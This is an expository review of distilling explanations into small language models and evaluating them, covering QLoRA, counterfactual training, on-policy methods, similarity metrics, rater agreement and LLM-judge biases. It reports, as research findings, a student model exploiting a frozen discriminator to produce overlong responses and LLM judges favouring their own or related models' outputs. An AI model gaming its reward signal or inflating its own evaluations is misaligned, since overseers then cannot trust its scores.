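*QLoRA* (2023) reduces memory further by storing the frozen parameters in 4 bits each instead of the usual 16, so eight billion parameters take up about 4 gigabytes instead of 16. Four bits allow only 16 values. Because a model's parameters tend to follow a bell-shaped distribution, the method spaces these values so that each stands for an equal share of the parameters. It also compresses the scaling constants that this rounding requires, which saves about 0.37 bits per parameter according to *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026), and moves data to the computer's main memory when the graphics card is briefly full. The adapters stay in 16 bits because training consists of many small adjustments that would be lost if rounded to 4 bits. With these techniques, a single ordinary graphics card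 can train a model of several billion parameters, as *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes.

The clinic must also choose how many times to go through the examples. O'Neill's team found that after about two passes, the loss on held-out data began to rise, the quality of the output stopped improving, and the models got worse at following general instructions. They got better results from adding new examples than from repeating old ones.

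### Answer, explanation, or both?

If the student has to decide on urgency as well as explain it, the clinic must choose how to combine the two outputs in training.

The simplest design trains the student on answers alone, which leaves the clinic without explanations. Another puts the explanation and the answer into one text, explanation first, and applies the loss to all of it. In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues compared both with a third design that treats answer and explanation as separate tasks. Each letter would appear twice, once with a "label" tag, where the student has to produce the answer, and once with a "rationale" tag, where it has to produce the explanation. The total loss is

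loss = loss on answers + λ × loss on explanations

where λ sets how much the explanations count. The table shows the accuracy of a student with 220 million parameters. The first two tests ask whether one sentence follows from another, and the others contain common-sense questions and arithmetic problems.

| Training design | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
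| Explanation, then answer | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Two tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

Two-task training did best on all four tests, though the gain was large only on ANLI. On two of the tests, writing the explanation first was no better than leaving it out. The team also preferred separate tasks because a user who wants only the answer doesn't have to wait for the explanation.

Better accuracy doesn't show that the student learned to reason from the explanations. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested three small students on three sets of questions. In all nine combinations, accuracy was higher when the explanation came after the answer than when it came before. One student, GPT-2, scored 63.1 on common-sense questions when trained on answers alone, 67.2 with the explanation first and 70.9 with the answer first. When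 the words of each explanation were shuffled into nonsense, the student that learned to write the nonsense before answering scored only 34.6, but the one that learned to write it afterwards still scored 69.6. Much of the benefit therefore came from training on a few relevant words next to the answer, whatever their order, so a clinic can't judge its student's explanations by the accuracy of its answers.

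Even so, there is a reason to put the explanation first. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it, and in the two-task design the student produces the two separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) preferred explanation-first training for this reason in *SCOTT*, but noticed that the student can still learn to ignore the explanation it has just written. Many questions contain clues that give away the answer, so the student can rely on those instead.

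Their remedy was *counterfactual training*. For example, one question asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, and the correct answer is no. The teacher is given the wrong answer, yes, and writes an explanation for it. The student is then trained to answer "yes" when given the question and this misleading explanation. The loss counts only the tokens of the answer, so the student isn't trained to write bad explanations. A keyword tells the student whether it is doing this exercise or the normal one. Because the same question now has two answers, depending on the explanation, the student can no longer rely only on a clue in the question. Students trained this way were about as accurate as others, and their explanations were a better guide to their answers. The clinic could copy this exercise with a teacher that returns only text, but it couldn't copy the team's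 technique for improving the teacher's explanations, which requires token probabilities.

Ordinary explanation-first training may also give the explanation some influence over the answer. Jiang and colleagues stopped their medical student model before and during its explanations and recorded the probability of the answer it would eventually give. Before the model had written anything, this probability averaged 0.75 without distillation and 0.64 after it. Midway through the explanation, it fell to 0.69 without distillation and 0.49 after it. The trained student was less committed to its answer at the start, which is evidence against the idea that it chooses an answer first and then writes an explanation to fit. It could still be relying on something in the question that the explanation omits.

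### Do better explanations in training make better explanations in use?

Hendriks and colleagues compared these designs in one experiment and asked people to rate the results. The teacher was Meta's LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters. The students were two sizes of Google's T5, with 220 and 770 million parameters, both very small by current standards. The training set had 9,741 common-sense questions with five options each, and the test set had another 1,221.

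They also tried to improve the explanations before training, with a procedure they call critique-revision prompting. The teacher first explains the correct answer. In response to a second prompt, it criticizes that explanation, and in response to a third, it rewrites the explanation in light of the criticism. The criticism was often exaggerated, but the rewritten explanations, though longer, added relevant detail and distinguished the options better.

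The team trained four students of each size, one with counterfactual training, one with two-task training, and two with both. One of these two learned from the original explanations and the other from the revised ones.

Two-task training was more accurate than counterfactual training, by 12.7 percentage points for the small student and 6.2 for the larger one. Adding counterfactual training to the two tasks lowered the small student's accuracy by 4.7 points and made no significant difference to the larger one's. Revising the explanations lowered the larger student's accuracy by 2.2 points, and the small student's gain of 2.3 points was not significant. Hendriks and colleagues suspect that the longer explanations confused the students.

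For the ratings, 117 people recruited online each read twelve explanations, three from each student. They scored them from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- plausibility, whether the explanation is sound and reasonable
- understandability, whether it is clear
- completeness, whether it has the relevant detail
- satisfaction, whether the reader feels they understand enough
- contrastiveness, whether it says why this answer is right and another is not

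The explanations all came from questions that the student had answered correctly, so the ratings don't show how a student explains a wrong answer.

After adjustment for length, the student with only counterfactual training averaged 4.04 on a five-point scale across the five qualities. Two-task training scored 0.138 higher, and the combined method scored 0.109 higher without revision and 0.284 higher with it. Revision therefore added about 0.175 points, mostly in completeness and contrastiveness. The other three qualities did not differ significantly between students. The gain from revision is small compared with the difference between American and British raters, which is about three times as large, with Americans scoring the explanations 0.54 points lower. The gain may also be partly specific to this set-up, since the team tried revision only with the combined method, not with two-task training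 alone.

Hendriks and colleagues think their results contradict Wang and colleagues' case for counterfactual training, but they measured whether people found an explanation good, while Wang and colleagues measured whether it helped to predict the student's answer. A student could easily improve on one and not the other. A clinic that wants readable explanations of marks that nurses have already made needs neither two-task nor counterfactual training. It could try adding a round of critique and revision, which takes only two more requests per letter, but the nurses should check whether the longer explanations are still true.

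### Learning from the student's own attempts

In all of these designs, the student continues the teacher's text during training but its own text in use. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*. If the student makes a mistake early on, it is in a situation its training didn't cover, and later errors can build on the first. Training also uses only good examples, so the student never learns which of its own tendencies to avoid.

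Several newer methods give the student feedback on its own attempts. The teacher's probabilities can be used to score each attempt, so feedback is harder to get from a commercial teacher that doesn't provide them.

Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), the method in Ye and colleagues, trains a second model, the *discriminator*, to score the student's responses. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student and learns to score the teacher's responses higher than the student's. The student then writes eight responses to each prompt, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. As the student improves, the discriminator continues to train on its latest responses. When the team froze the discriminator instead, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 steps and produced responses of up to 1,300 tokens.

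The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered 200,000 requests taken from real chats. The students had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. An older model, GPT-4o, wrote its own answer to each test request and scored the student's answer against it, with 50 meaning a tie. The seven-billion-parameter student scored 48.7 before training, 49.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text and 50.8 after GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. On requests unlike those in training, fine-tuning sometimes lowered the score, while GAD raised it. In nearly every comparison, human judges also preferred the GAD student's responses to the fine-tuned student's more than half the time. The GAD responses were longer, averaging about 414 tokens against 320, which may account for part of the preference.

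This training took about 30 hours on 16 high-end graphics cards for the largest student, which no clinic is likely to have. Chen's team replaced the discriminator with a simpler source of feedback. They recorded the student's answers before any training, paired each with the teacher's answer to the same request, and trained the student to favour the teacher's answers and avoid its own. Their method matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons and cut training time for the seven-billion-parameter student from 40 hours to about 4. Bad examples from a different model worked less well, because they showed the student mistakes it would not have made. The method assumes that the teacher's answer is nearly always better, which is fair for a small student.

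The gains from GAD don't seem to extend to harder problems. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GAD with a newer teacher, GPT-5.2, and a four-billion-parameter student. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the student's accuracy rose only from 24.2% to 27.5%. They then had the teacher compare several of its own solutions with the student's attempts, list criteria that the attempts were failing, and mark each attempt against the list. This raised the accuracy to 65.0%. In a separate comparison with an open-weight teacher, marking against criteria also beat two methods that used the teacher's probabilities. The probability that the teacher gave to an attempt predicted its correctness worse than chance, perhaps because familiar phrasing raises the probability. So losing access to probabilities may matter less than it seems, if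 the teacher can read the student's work. On a test of medical conversations, however, the criteria added only 1.6 points to a score of 83.3.

Tan and colleagues' method, ExGRPO, also trains on the student's attempts but uses questions as the feedback. The teacher, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote up to ten kinds of follow-up question for every training problem, such as what would change if a premise said "most" instead of "all". After three passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's replies, the student worked through several of these questions in a row and then answered the original problem. The student received a reward for a correct final answer and a bonus if the full series of questions led to more correct answers than a shorter series.

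Average accuracy across eight reasoning datasets rose from 46.8% to 67.2% for Google's seven-billion-parameter Gemma and from 78.0% to 82.5% for Qwen2.5, a stronger model of the same size. Fine-tuning alone on the same material raised them to about 53% and 79%. The reinforcement step needs that fine-tuning first, since students that skipped it and learned only from the reward for correct answers fell to 12% and 16%. The bonus for the full series added 5.4 points for Gemma and 1.3 for Qwen. Tan and colleagues report a 6-point lead over earlier methods for Gemma, but ExGRPO's lead was only 1.8 points over another method in their results that trains on the student's attempts.

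The main results for all these methods concern answers to questions or replies in a chat, but Hong and colleagues also checked the student's worked solutions to competition mathematics problems. A language model marked the solutions, which passed 44.6% of its checks for sound reasoning early in training and 58.9% at the end. So the reasoning can improve along with the answers, at least when the feedback covers both. ExGRPO rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't penalise a false statement on the way to a correct answer. The clinic could in principle reward something closer to what it needs, such as an explanation in which every number appears in the letter. Until someone tests that, ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA is the sensible first attempt, and Chen's method is an affordable second one if the student keeps returning to bad habits.

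## How is a distilled explanation compared with the teacher's?

The clinic can compare the student's explanations with the teacher's on invented letters that it kept out of training. For real letters, it has to assess the student's explanations without a teacher's version to compare them with. The simplest measures calculate how similar two texts are. The others need a person or another model to judge the explanations.

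### Similarity to the teacher's text

ROUGE, a family of scores designed for summaries, counts the words that two texts share. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the student's text + words in the teacher's text)

Suppose a letter describes six weeks of trouble swallowing, and the teacher writes, "The referral is urgent because the patient has had trouble swallowing for six weeks." One student copies almost all the wording but gives the wrong reason: "The referral is urgent because the patient has had trouble sleeping for six weeks." Another gives the right reason in different words: "She needs an early appointment because food has been sticking in her throat for six weeks."

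The teacher's sentence has 14 words. The wrong explanation also has 14 and shares 13 of them, so it scores 26/28 = 0.93. The right one has 16 words and shares five ("because", "has", "for", "six" and "weeks"), so it scores 10/30 = 0.33. The wrong explanation also scores higher on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and on ROUGE-L, which counts the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps.

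| | Wrong cause, copied wording | Right cause, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.93 | 0.33 |

BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, and the program matches each word with the closest one in the other text. This helps with paraphrases, but *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the measure, reports high scores for translations that said "Tuesday" instead of "Monday" or "English" instead of "German language". *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a test in which BERTScore and a similar measure also gave high similarity scores to sentences paired with their negated versions. In *MedMeta* (2026), language models wrote the conclusions of medical reviews from either the real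 evidence or a negated version of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's conclusions had a BERTScore of 0.855 with the real evidence and 0.845 with the negated evidence. For an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, the conclusions from negated evidence scored slightly higher.

Muhebwa and Osman (2025), in *Causal Distillation*, proposed a measure intended to capture cause and effect. Their teacher, GPT-4, explained how evidence from Wikipedia supported or contradicted claims about the climate, and they trained three small students on the explanations. Their score, Causal Explanation Coherence (CEC), turns each sentence into a list of numbers, finds the most similar sentence in the other text, and averages the results in both directions:

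CEC = ½ × (average best match of the student's sentences + average best match of the teacher's sentences)

The formula has no term for causes. If each explanation is one sentence long, as in the swallowing example, CEC is the similarity between the two sentences, which tends to be very high when they differ in only one word.

The three students scored between 0.86 and 0.91 on CEC and between 0.62 and 0.72 on BERTScore, so CEC separated them less clearly. The paper's introduction states that CEC tracks human judgements of quality more consistently than existing measures do, but its experiments include no human ratings. A test on 100 pairs of explanations found that CEC gives higher scores than BERTScore (0.908 against 0.720 on average), but so would a measure that gave every text full marks. Muhebwa and Osman acknowledge that CEC doesn't check facts, and they found that their students sometimes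 reversed cause and effect. In their sample output, the teacher wrote that summer sea ice may disappear during the 21st century, and the student wrote that it may do so *by* the 21st century.

*Tell Me Why* (Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic scores with human ratings. It used a dataset of public-health claims, each with a journalist's explanation of the verdict. Several models wrote explanations, and five annotators spent about 250 hours rating 520 of them. No automatic score correlated above 0.24 with any human rating. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and the strictest overall rating was about −0.04 when the models received the verdict and −0.01 when they had to work it out. Similarity scores can still show that training has changed a student's style, or that something has gone badly wrong, but they can't show that an explanation is right.

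### Yes-or-no rubrics

A rubric is a list of specific questions about a text. For the swallowing letter, the questions might be whether the explanation mentions the difficulty in swallowing and whether every symptom it mentions appears in the letter. The sentence about sleeping fails both and the one about food sticking passes both, so the rubric corrects ROUGE's mistake. A rubric misses errors that its questions don't cover, such as a wrong waiting time.

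The annotators in the public-health study judged each explanation on seven criteria, most of them close to yes-or-no questions: whether it repeated the claim, repeated itself, contradicted itself, contradicted the source article, added outside information or left out something important, and whether a reader could work out the verdict from it. The team tested ten combinations of model and training method on 52 claims each. Depending on the combination, 23% to 48% of the models' explanations met all seven criteria, compared with 19% of the journalists' explanations, which were intended as the gold standard. With only 52 claims, the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

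The rubric partly explains this result. It counted information from outside the article as a fault, and half of the journalists' explanations contained some, although a good fact-checker consults several sources. Other gold explanations were wrong because software had collected them from websites. The gold explanation for a claim about a brain supplement was a passage about Australian bushfires. A student model fine-tuned on this dataset explained the same claim with a report of an earthquake in Indonesia, probably because its training examples contained similar mismatches.

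The study also shows that a model can score higher for closeness to poor references while its explanations get worse. Vicuna, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, had a ROUGE-1 score of 36 after fine-tuning, compared with 26 when its prompt contained sample explanations. But only 40% of its explanations met all seven criteria after fine-tuning, compared with 48% with the samples. The clinic should therefore have nurses rate the reference explanations along with the student's, without telling them which is which.

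### Blind rankings and *The False Promise*

In a blind ranking, a rater sees two or more explanations in random order, without their authors' names, and picks the best. The rater can take into account qualities that a rubric leaves out, but can also be influenced by anything else that makes a text attractive, such as length, neat structure or a confident tone.

A 2023 study shows how misleading this can be. Developers had begun fine-tuning open-weight models on ChatGPT's replies and reporting that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained imitation models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, and rated about 70% of the best model's replies as equal or better. GPT-4's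 ratings showed the same trends.

Tests with definite answers gave different results. On questions about facts in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before learning to imitate ChatGPT and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The imitators had mostly learned style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, they also used one 81% of the time, up from 13%. Their word overlap with ChatGPT rose from 19.5 to 42.5, close to the 49.2 overlap between two ChatGPT replies to the same request. The clinic can measure this ceiling for its own task by asking the teacher to explain each invented letter twice. A student whose overlap approaches the ceiling has copied about as much of the teacher's wording as the measure can detect.

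The paper's title is more negative than its results on narrow tasks. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test, its score rose from 20% to 27%. Explaining referral letters is a narrow task too, so this result is more relevant to the clinic than the failure of general imitation. The base models were also weak by today's standards.

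Later work supports part of the original argument. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates a teacher's reasoning patterns from its knowledge. A student that learned only the patterns answered more mathematics problems correctly, but it didn't solve a larger share when given many attempts at each. That share rose only when the training data added new knowledge. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar distinction for methods that train a student on its own attempts. The rise in false statements in the medical experiment described earlier is also consistent with these findings.

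Distilled students can now do much more than copy a tone. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), distilled reasoning models averaged 90% accuracy across six kinds of problem, though only 67% on the intuitive ones. The imitation models of 2023 failed tests like these, which have checkable answers. But high scores on such tests don't show how good a model's explanations are. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that matching the teacher on one score doesn't show that a student has kept any ability the score doesn't measure.

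### Can a reader use the explanation?

Another approach is to test what people can do with the explanation. In the public-health study, annotators read each explanation and guessed whether the claim was true, false, mixed or unproven. Their guesses had an F-score of 79 with explanations from GPT-4, which was given the verdict but no sample explanations, and 42 with the journalists' explanations.

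A model can do well on this test by stating the verdict without giving a reason for it. For example, in response to a claim that the US government had shut down its child-abduction alerts, one of Meta's Llama models wrote only that the programme had not shut down. Of the GPT-4 explanations that scored 79, 44% repeated the claim. Zarharan and colleagues therefore recommend applying all seven criteria together.

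The clinic could improve the test by deleting words such as "urgent" from each explanation before a nurse guesses the mark. Six weeks of trouble sleeping would probably lead the nurse to guess "routine", which would expose the error. Catching errors will be part of the nurses' daily work, so the clinic could also plant a few wrong explanations next to real letters and count how many they catch, though neither test measures faithfulness.

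### Do the raters agree?

Rubrics, rankings and reader tests all depend on the people who apply them. Suppose two nurses each mark the same 100 explanations as correct or wrong. They agree that 90 are correct and 2 are wrong. Of the other 8, each nurse marks 4 as wrong that the other marks as correct. They agree on 92% of the explanations overall, but on only 2 of the 10 that at least one of them marked wrong.

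Cohen's kappa is much lower than the raw agreement of 92%. Each nurse marks 94% as correct, so two people marking at random at those rates would agree 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of the time. Kappa is then (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29, which is poor. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another measure, AC1, because kappa can be very low when nearly all items belong to one category, even if the raters seldom disagree. AC1 uses the same formula but, when there are two categories, estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share marked correct. This gives 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.920 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. If the nurses marked about half of the explanations wrong, the two measures would be about the same.

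| Both say correct | Both say wrong | Disagree | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 | 8 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Reporting only the better-looking number would be a mistake. AC1 is high because the nurses agree about most explanations, while kappa is low because they hardly agree about which ones are wrong. At least one nurse objected to ten explanations, and both objected to two of those, so the error rate is 10% if one objection is enough and 2% if both nurses must object. With that much uncertainty, the clinic couldn't tell a student that is wrong 5% of the time from a teacher that is wrong 3% of the time. It would do better to publish the counts with both statistics, and to have the nurses discuss their disagreements and rewrite the instructions before rating more explanations.

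After three rounds of practice and discussion, the annotators in the public-health study agreed at least 94% of the time on whether an explanation repeated itself or added outside information, and 71% of the time on whether it left something important out. These are raw percentages, and self-repetition was rare, so some of that agreement would have happened by chance. The annotators agreed least about omissions, which may be the more important fault in a medical explanation.

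The same statistics can test how well a language model works as a judge. In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) had ten models explain 2,194 concepts, once for the general public and once for experts. Two judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored the explanations, and human annotators checked 50 per model. Judges and annotators agreed more on explanations for the public than on those for experts. They also agreed more on the strongest and weakest models than on those in the middle, where kappa was moderate to substantial (0.6 is the usual threshold for "substantial").

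A distilled student tends to be in that middle range. The team fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on four larger models' explanations of 300 concepts. The student's score for explanations aimed at the public rose from 2.74 to 3.18 out of 5, while the larger models scored between 4.17 and 4.25. The judges were therefore less reliable for explanations of about the student's final quality. Two of the four teachers, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, were also from the same model families as the two judges, which could have raised the student's score.

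### LLM judges and their own students

Many studies use an LLM judge because it can grade thousands of explanations in the time a nurse needs for a few. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several known biases of such judges, including preferences for responses in a certain position, for longer responses and for a certain emotional tone, as well as *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own output.

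Self-preference is hard to measure, because a judge that ranks its own answer first may be right. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, got round this by holding the answer fixed. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 real questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. The measure for each answer is

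bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is 2 positions. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average, including models whose answers the panel ranked among the worst. A scoring rubric didn't remove the bias, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it only slightly. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

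Precise questions don't remove self-preference either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test, to count how often a judge wrongly passed a failed item. On the coding tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do this for its own work as for that of unrelated models, though wrong passes were rare because 97% of its verdicts were correct. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and questions about emergency referrals were among the more susceptible. However, five of the twelve judges were stricter with their own medical answers than with other models'. Self-preference was also much weaker with rubrics than when a judge chose between two texts,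 which is a good reason for the clinic to prefer a rubric.

In distillation, the judge usually grades a student's text rather than its own, but its preference for its own writing can also benefit a student that has learned to write like it. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Preference Leakage* (2025) with three teachers: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 requests, and the team trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students against each other.

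The team's leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. It was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini students built on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. If the students were evenly matched, each would win about 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and about 38% with the other. The Llama and Gemini pair showed a similar bias, but the GPT-4o and Llama pair showed almost none. The smallest students benefited most from this bias, perhaps because they learn little from the training data besides recurring features such as format. The bias therefore matters for a clinic whose student has to fit on an ordinary computer.

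The judges didn't seem to recognise their students, as they did no better than guessing when asked to identify a related student's text. The students did have recognisable styles, because a small classifier could tell which of the three had written a response 82% of the time. Rewriting the responses to remove that style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, showed the least leakage, which may be why Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li found no sign of self-preference when Gemini graded explanations of logical rules.

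Using a different model from the teacher's company as the judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were from older series. In the GAD experiments described earlier, GPT-4o graded students of GPT-5-Chat, so shared style may have helped whichever student copied its teacher more closely, although human judges also preferred the GAD student.

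Panels of judges from several model families are the most common remedy, and Ansari and colleagues recommend them for clinical systems. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families was at least as accurate as the individual judges and less biased, though some bias remained. Most of the benefit came from including good judges, and less from mixing families. Dropping the rubric questions on which judges disagreed also helped.

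In Li and colleagues' tests on comparisons that people had already decided, telling the judge to be fair did not reduce its bias towards its students, which went from 17.8 to 18.3 on their scale. Having the judge reason step by step reduced the bias to 15.6. Paraphrasing the responses, which had helped in their other experiment, raised it to 18.7. The best remedy was to estimate the bias on a separate set of examples and correct the judge's scores for it, which reduced the bias to 7.3.

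The clinic can apply the same correction if its nurses first rate about a hundred explanations. For real letters, it can use only open-weight judges run on site, which may belong to the same model family as the student. If the student is a Qwen model trained on GPT's explanations, for example, the clinic should look for local judges from neither family and have the nurses read the explanations on which those judges disagree.

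## How much quality is lost in practice?

After training, a small student model is usually much better than it was before and slightly worse than its teacher. The size of the gap depends on the task, the student model and who is judging. Lee Solano and colleagues measured this gap most thoroughly, using explanations of beginners' programming errors.

### Explaining compiler errors

At a large Australian university, students learning C can ask a tool called DCC Help to explain errors in their code. The tool logged about 230,000 requests between September 2023 and February 2025. Researchers drew their 40,000 training examples from the first two teaching periods and capped the number from any one week, so that errors typical of assignment deadlines wouldn't dominate. For each error, GPT-4.1 wrote one sentence on what the message meant, one or two on the likely cause, and one or two giving hints.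 The researchers instructed it not to give the solution in code.

The students were Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, which have about 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each was trained with QLoRA in one pass through the examples, on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory.

The test errors came from later teaching periods. Eight systems explained each one: GPT-4.1, the three student models before and after training, and DCC Help, which had used GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. Four experienced teaching staff judged the explanations of 100 errors, half from compiling a program and half from running it. Without knowing which system had written which explanation, they answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one, then ranked the eight explanations of each error from best (1) to worst (8). In the table, a "selective" explanation contains nothing wrong or irrelevant, and a "complete"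 one contains everything critical to understanding the error.

| Model | Correct | Selective | Complete | Met all eight criteria | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (teacher) | 92% | 90% | 87% | 32% | 3.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74% | 61% | 59% | 11% | 5.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 89% | 84% | 77% | 27% | 4.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 67% | 45% | 58% | 8% | 6.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 88% | 78% | 71% | 27% | 4.27 |
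| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 92% | 82% | 78% | 25% | 3.62 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 92% | 85% | 79% | 30% | 3.60 |

The two smaller models improved a great deal with training. The share of Qwen3-4B's explanations that were technically wrong fell from about a quarter to about a tenth. The raters ranked the untrained version first for 1% of the errors and the trained version first for 15%.

The trained Qwen3-4B still fell short of its teacher. Raters placed it above GPT-4.1 for 34% of compile-time errors and 36% of run-time errors. Two equally good systems would each win about half the time. Training closed 15 percentage points of the 18-point gap in correctness between Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1, but only a little over half of the gap in mean rank. Rankings also reflect how well an explanation selects the relevant facts and how useful its hints are, so a clinic that measured only correctness would underestimate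 the loss.

Qwen3-32B gained almost nothing from training. Its untrained version was already as accurate as GPT-4.1, and the raters preferred the trained version to the untrained one only 46% of the time. The clearest change was that it gave away the solution in 9% of cases instead of 19%. A model that can already do the task well mostly learns the teacher's format and habits from such training.

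All three trained students also did better than DCC Help, the tool pupils had been using. The raters placed the trained Qwen3-4B above it for 68% of compile-time errors and 78% of run-time errors. DCC Help's answers didn't follow the three-part format, so the raters may have noticed the difference. Even so, a department that relies on an older, cheaper commercial model could plausibly improve its explanations by switching to a small local one.

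### Where the judges and the experts disagreed

The team also had three LLM judges (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B) grade all eight systems' explanations of 8,000 errors, 64,000 explanations in total. Each judge wrote its own explanation of an error before grading the systems' explanations, and an explanation met a criterion only if all three judges passed it.

The judges agreed well with the experts on correctness (AC1 of 0.75) and on whether an explanation gave away the solution (0.74), but they barely agreed on completeness (0.05). The experts rated 87% of GPT-4.1's explanations complete and the judges 45%, while for the trained Qwen3-4B the figures were 77% and 28%. According to the judges, training also cut the share of complete explanations from Qwen3-32B from 63% to 38%, but the experts saw no real change. The rule that all three judges must agree may explain part of the gap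 between judges and experts, because it lets the strictest judge decide. Lee Solano and colleagues attribute the result to a fault in the judging rather than in the explanations. They also suspect that self-preference raised the scores of GPT-4.1 and the untrained Qwen3-32B, since both were also judges.

The judges also found a wider gap in correctness than the experts did, 11 points compared with 3. They passed 97% of GPT-4.1's explanations and 86% of the trained Qwen3-4B's. The experts' figure is based on only 100 errors and has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the two results are less contradictory than they look. The judges' figure is far more precise, but GPT-4.1 helped to produce it. The true difference is probably somewhere between the two.

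The experts' agreement with each other was high on correctness (0.84), moderate on completeness (0.56) and low on clarity, for which the paper gives both 0.20 and 0.29. On whether an explanation offered a guiding question or statement, it was −0.12, which is worse than chance. The share of explanations meeting all eight criteria depends partly on the last two criteria, so small differences in that column mean little.

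The team names other limits. All the errors came from one institution, so the student models may have learned its particular exercises. They also can't be expected to avoid GPT-4.1's biases. Nobody has yet tested the trained models in a classroom, so it is unknown whether pupils learn more from the better explanations.

### Hints, essays and job adverts

In an earlier project, *Hints-In-Browser*, Kotalwar, Gotovos and Singla (2024) trained two student models on GPT-4's explanations and hints for errors in Python programs, then compressed them from 16 bits per parameter to 4 so that they could run in a web browser on a pupil's own laptop. Human raters counted a hint as good only if it was correct, informative and easy to understand, and didn't reveal too much.

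| Model | Untrained | Trained | Trained, then compressed to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36% | 77% | 64% |
| Phi-3-3.8B | 27% | 51% | 36% |

On the same 71 programs, GPT-4 gave good hints 89% of the time, GPT-4o mini 72% and GPT-3.5 34%. All these models are now old, but the losses from compression are still relevant. When compressed, Llama-3-8B lost about a third of what it had gained from training, and Phi-3 lost well over half. A student trained with QLoRA learns with its parameters already rounded to 4 bits, so it should lose less, though Kotalwar and colleagues didn't test this. The clinic should evaluate the exact version of the student it plans to install.

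They also varied the amount of training data for one set of exercises. Llama-3-8B's share of good hints rose from 52% to 60% with a tenth of the data, 68% with half of it and 96% with all of it. With all the data, test programs differed from their closest match in the training set by only about six tokens on average, so the student model may have done well partly because it was trained on nearly the same mistakes. That would help in a course that sets the same exercises every year, but less with letters that vary from patient to patient.

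*Fine-Tuning Models for Automated Code Review Feedback* (Kumar, Lones and colleagues, 2026) used much less data, 425 examples of Java errors with feedback from DeepSeek-R1, five for each of 85 common mistakes. The student model was Code Llama, an older model with seven billion parameters. An instructor who was also one of the researchers rated the trained model higher on all four criteria than the same model given sample answers in its prompt instead. Pupils considered its feedback as effective as ChatGPT's, but only seven took part, and they looked at four programs.

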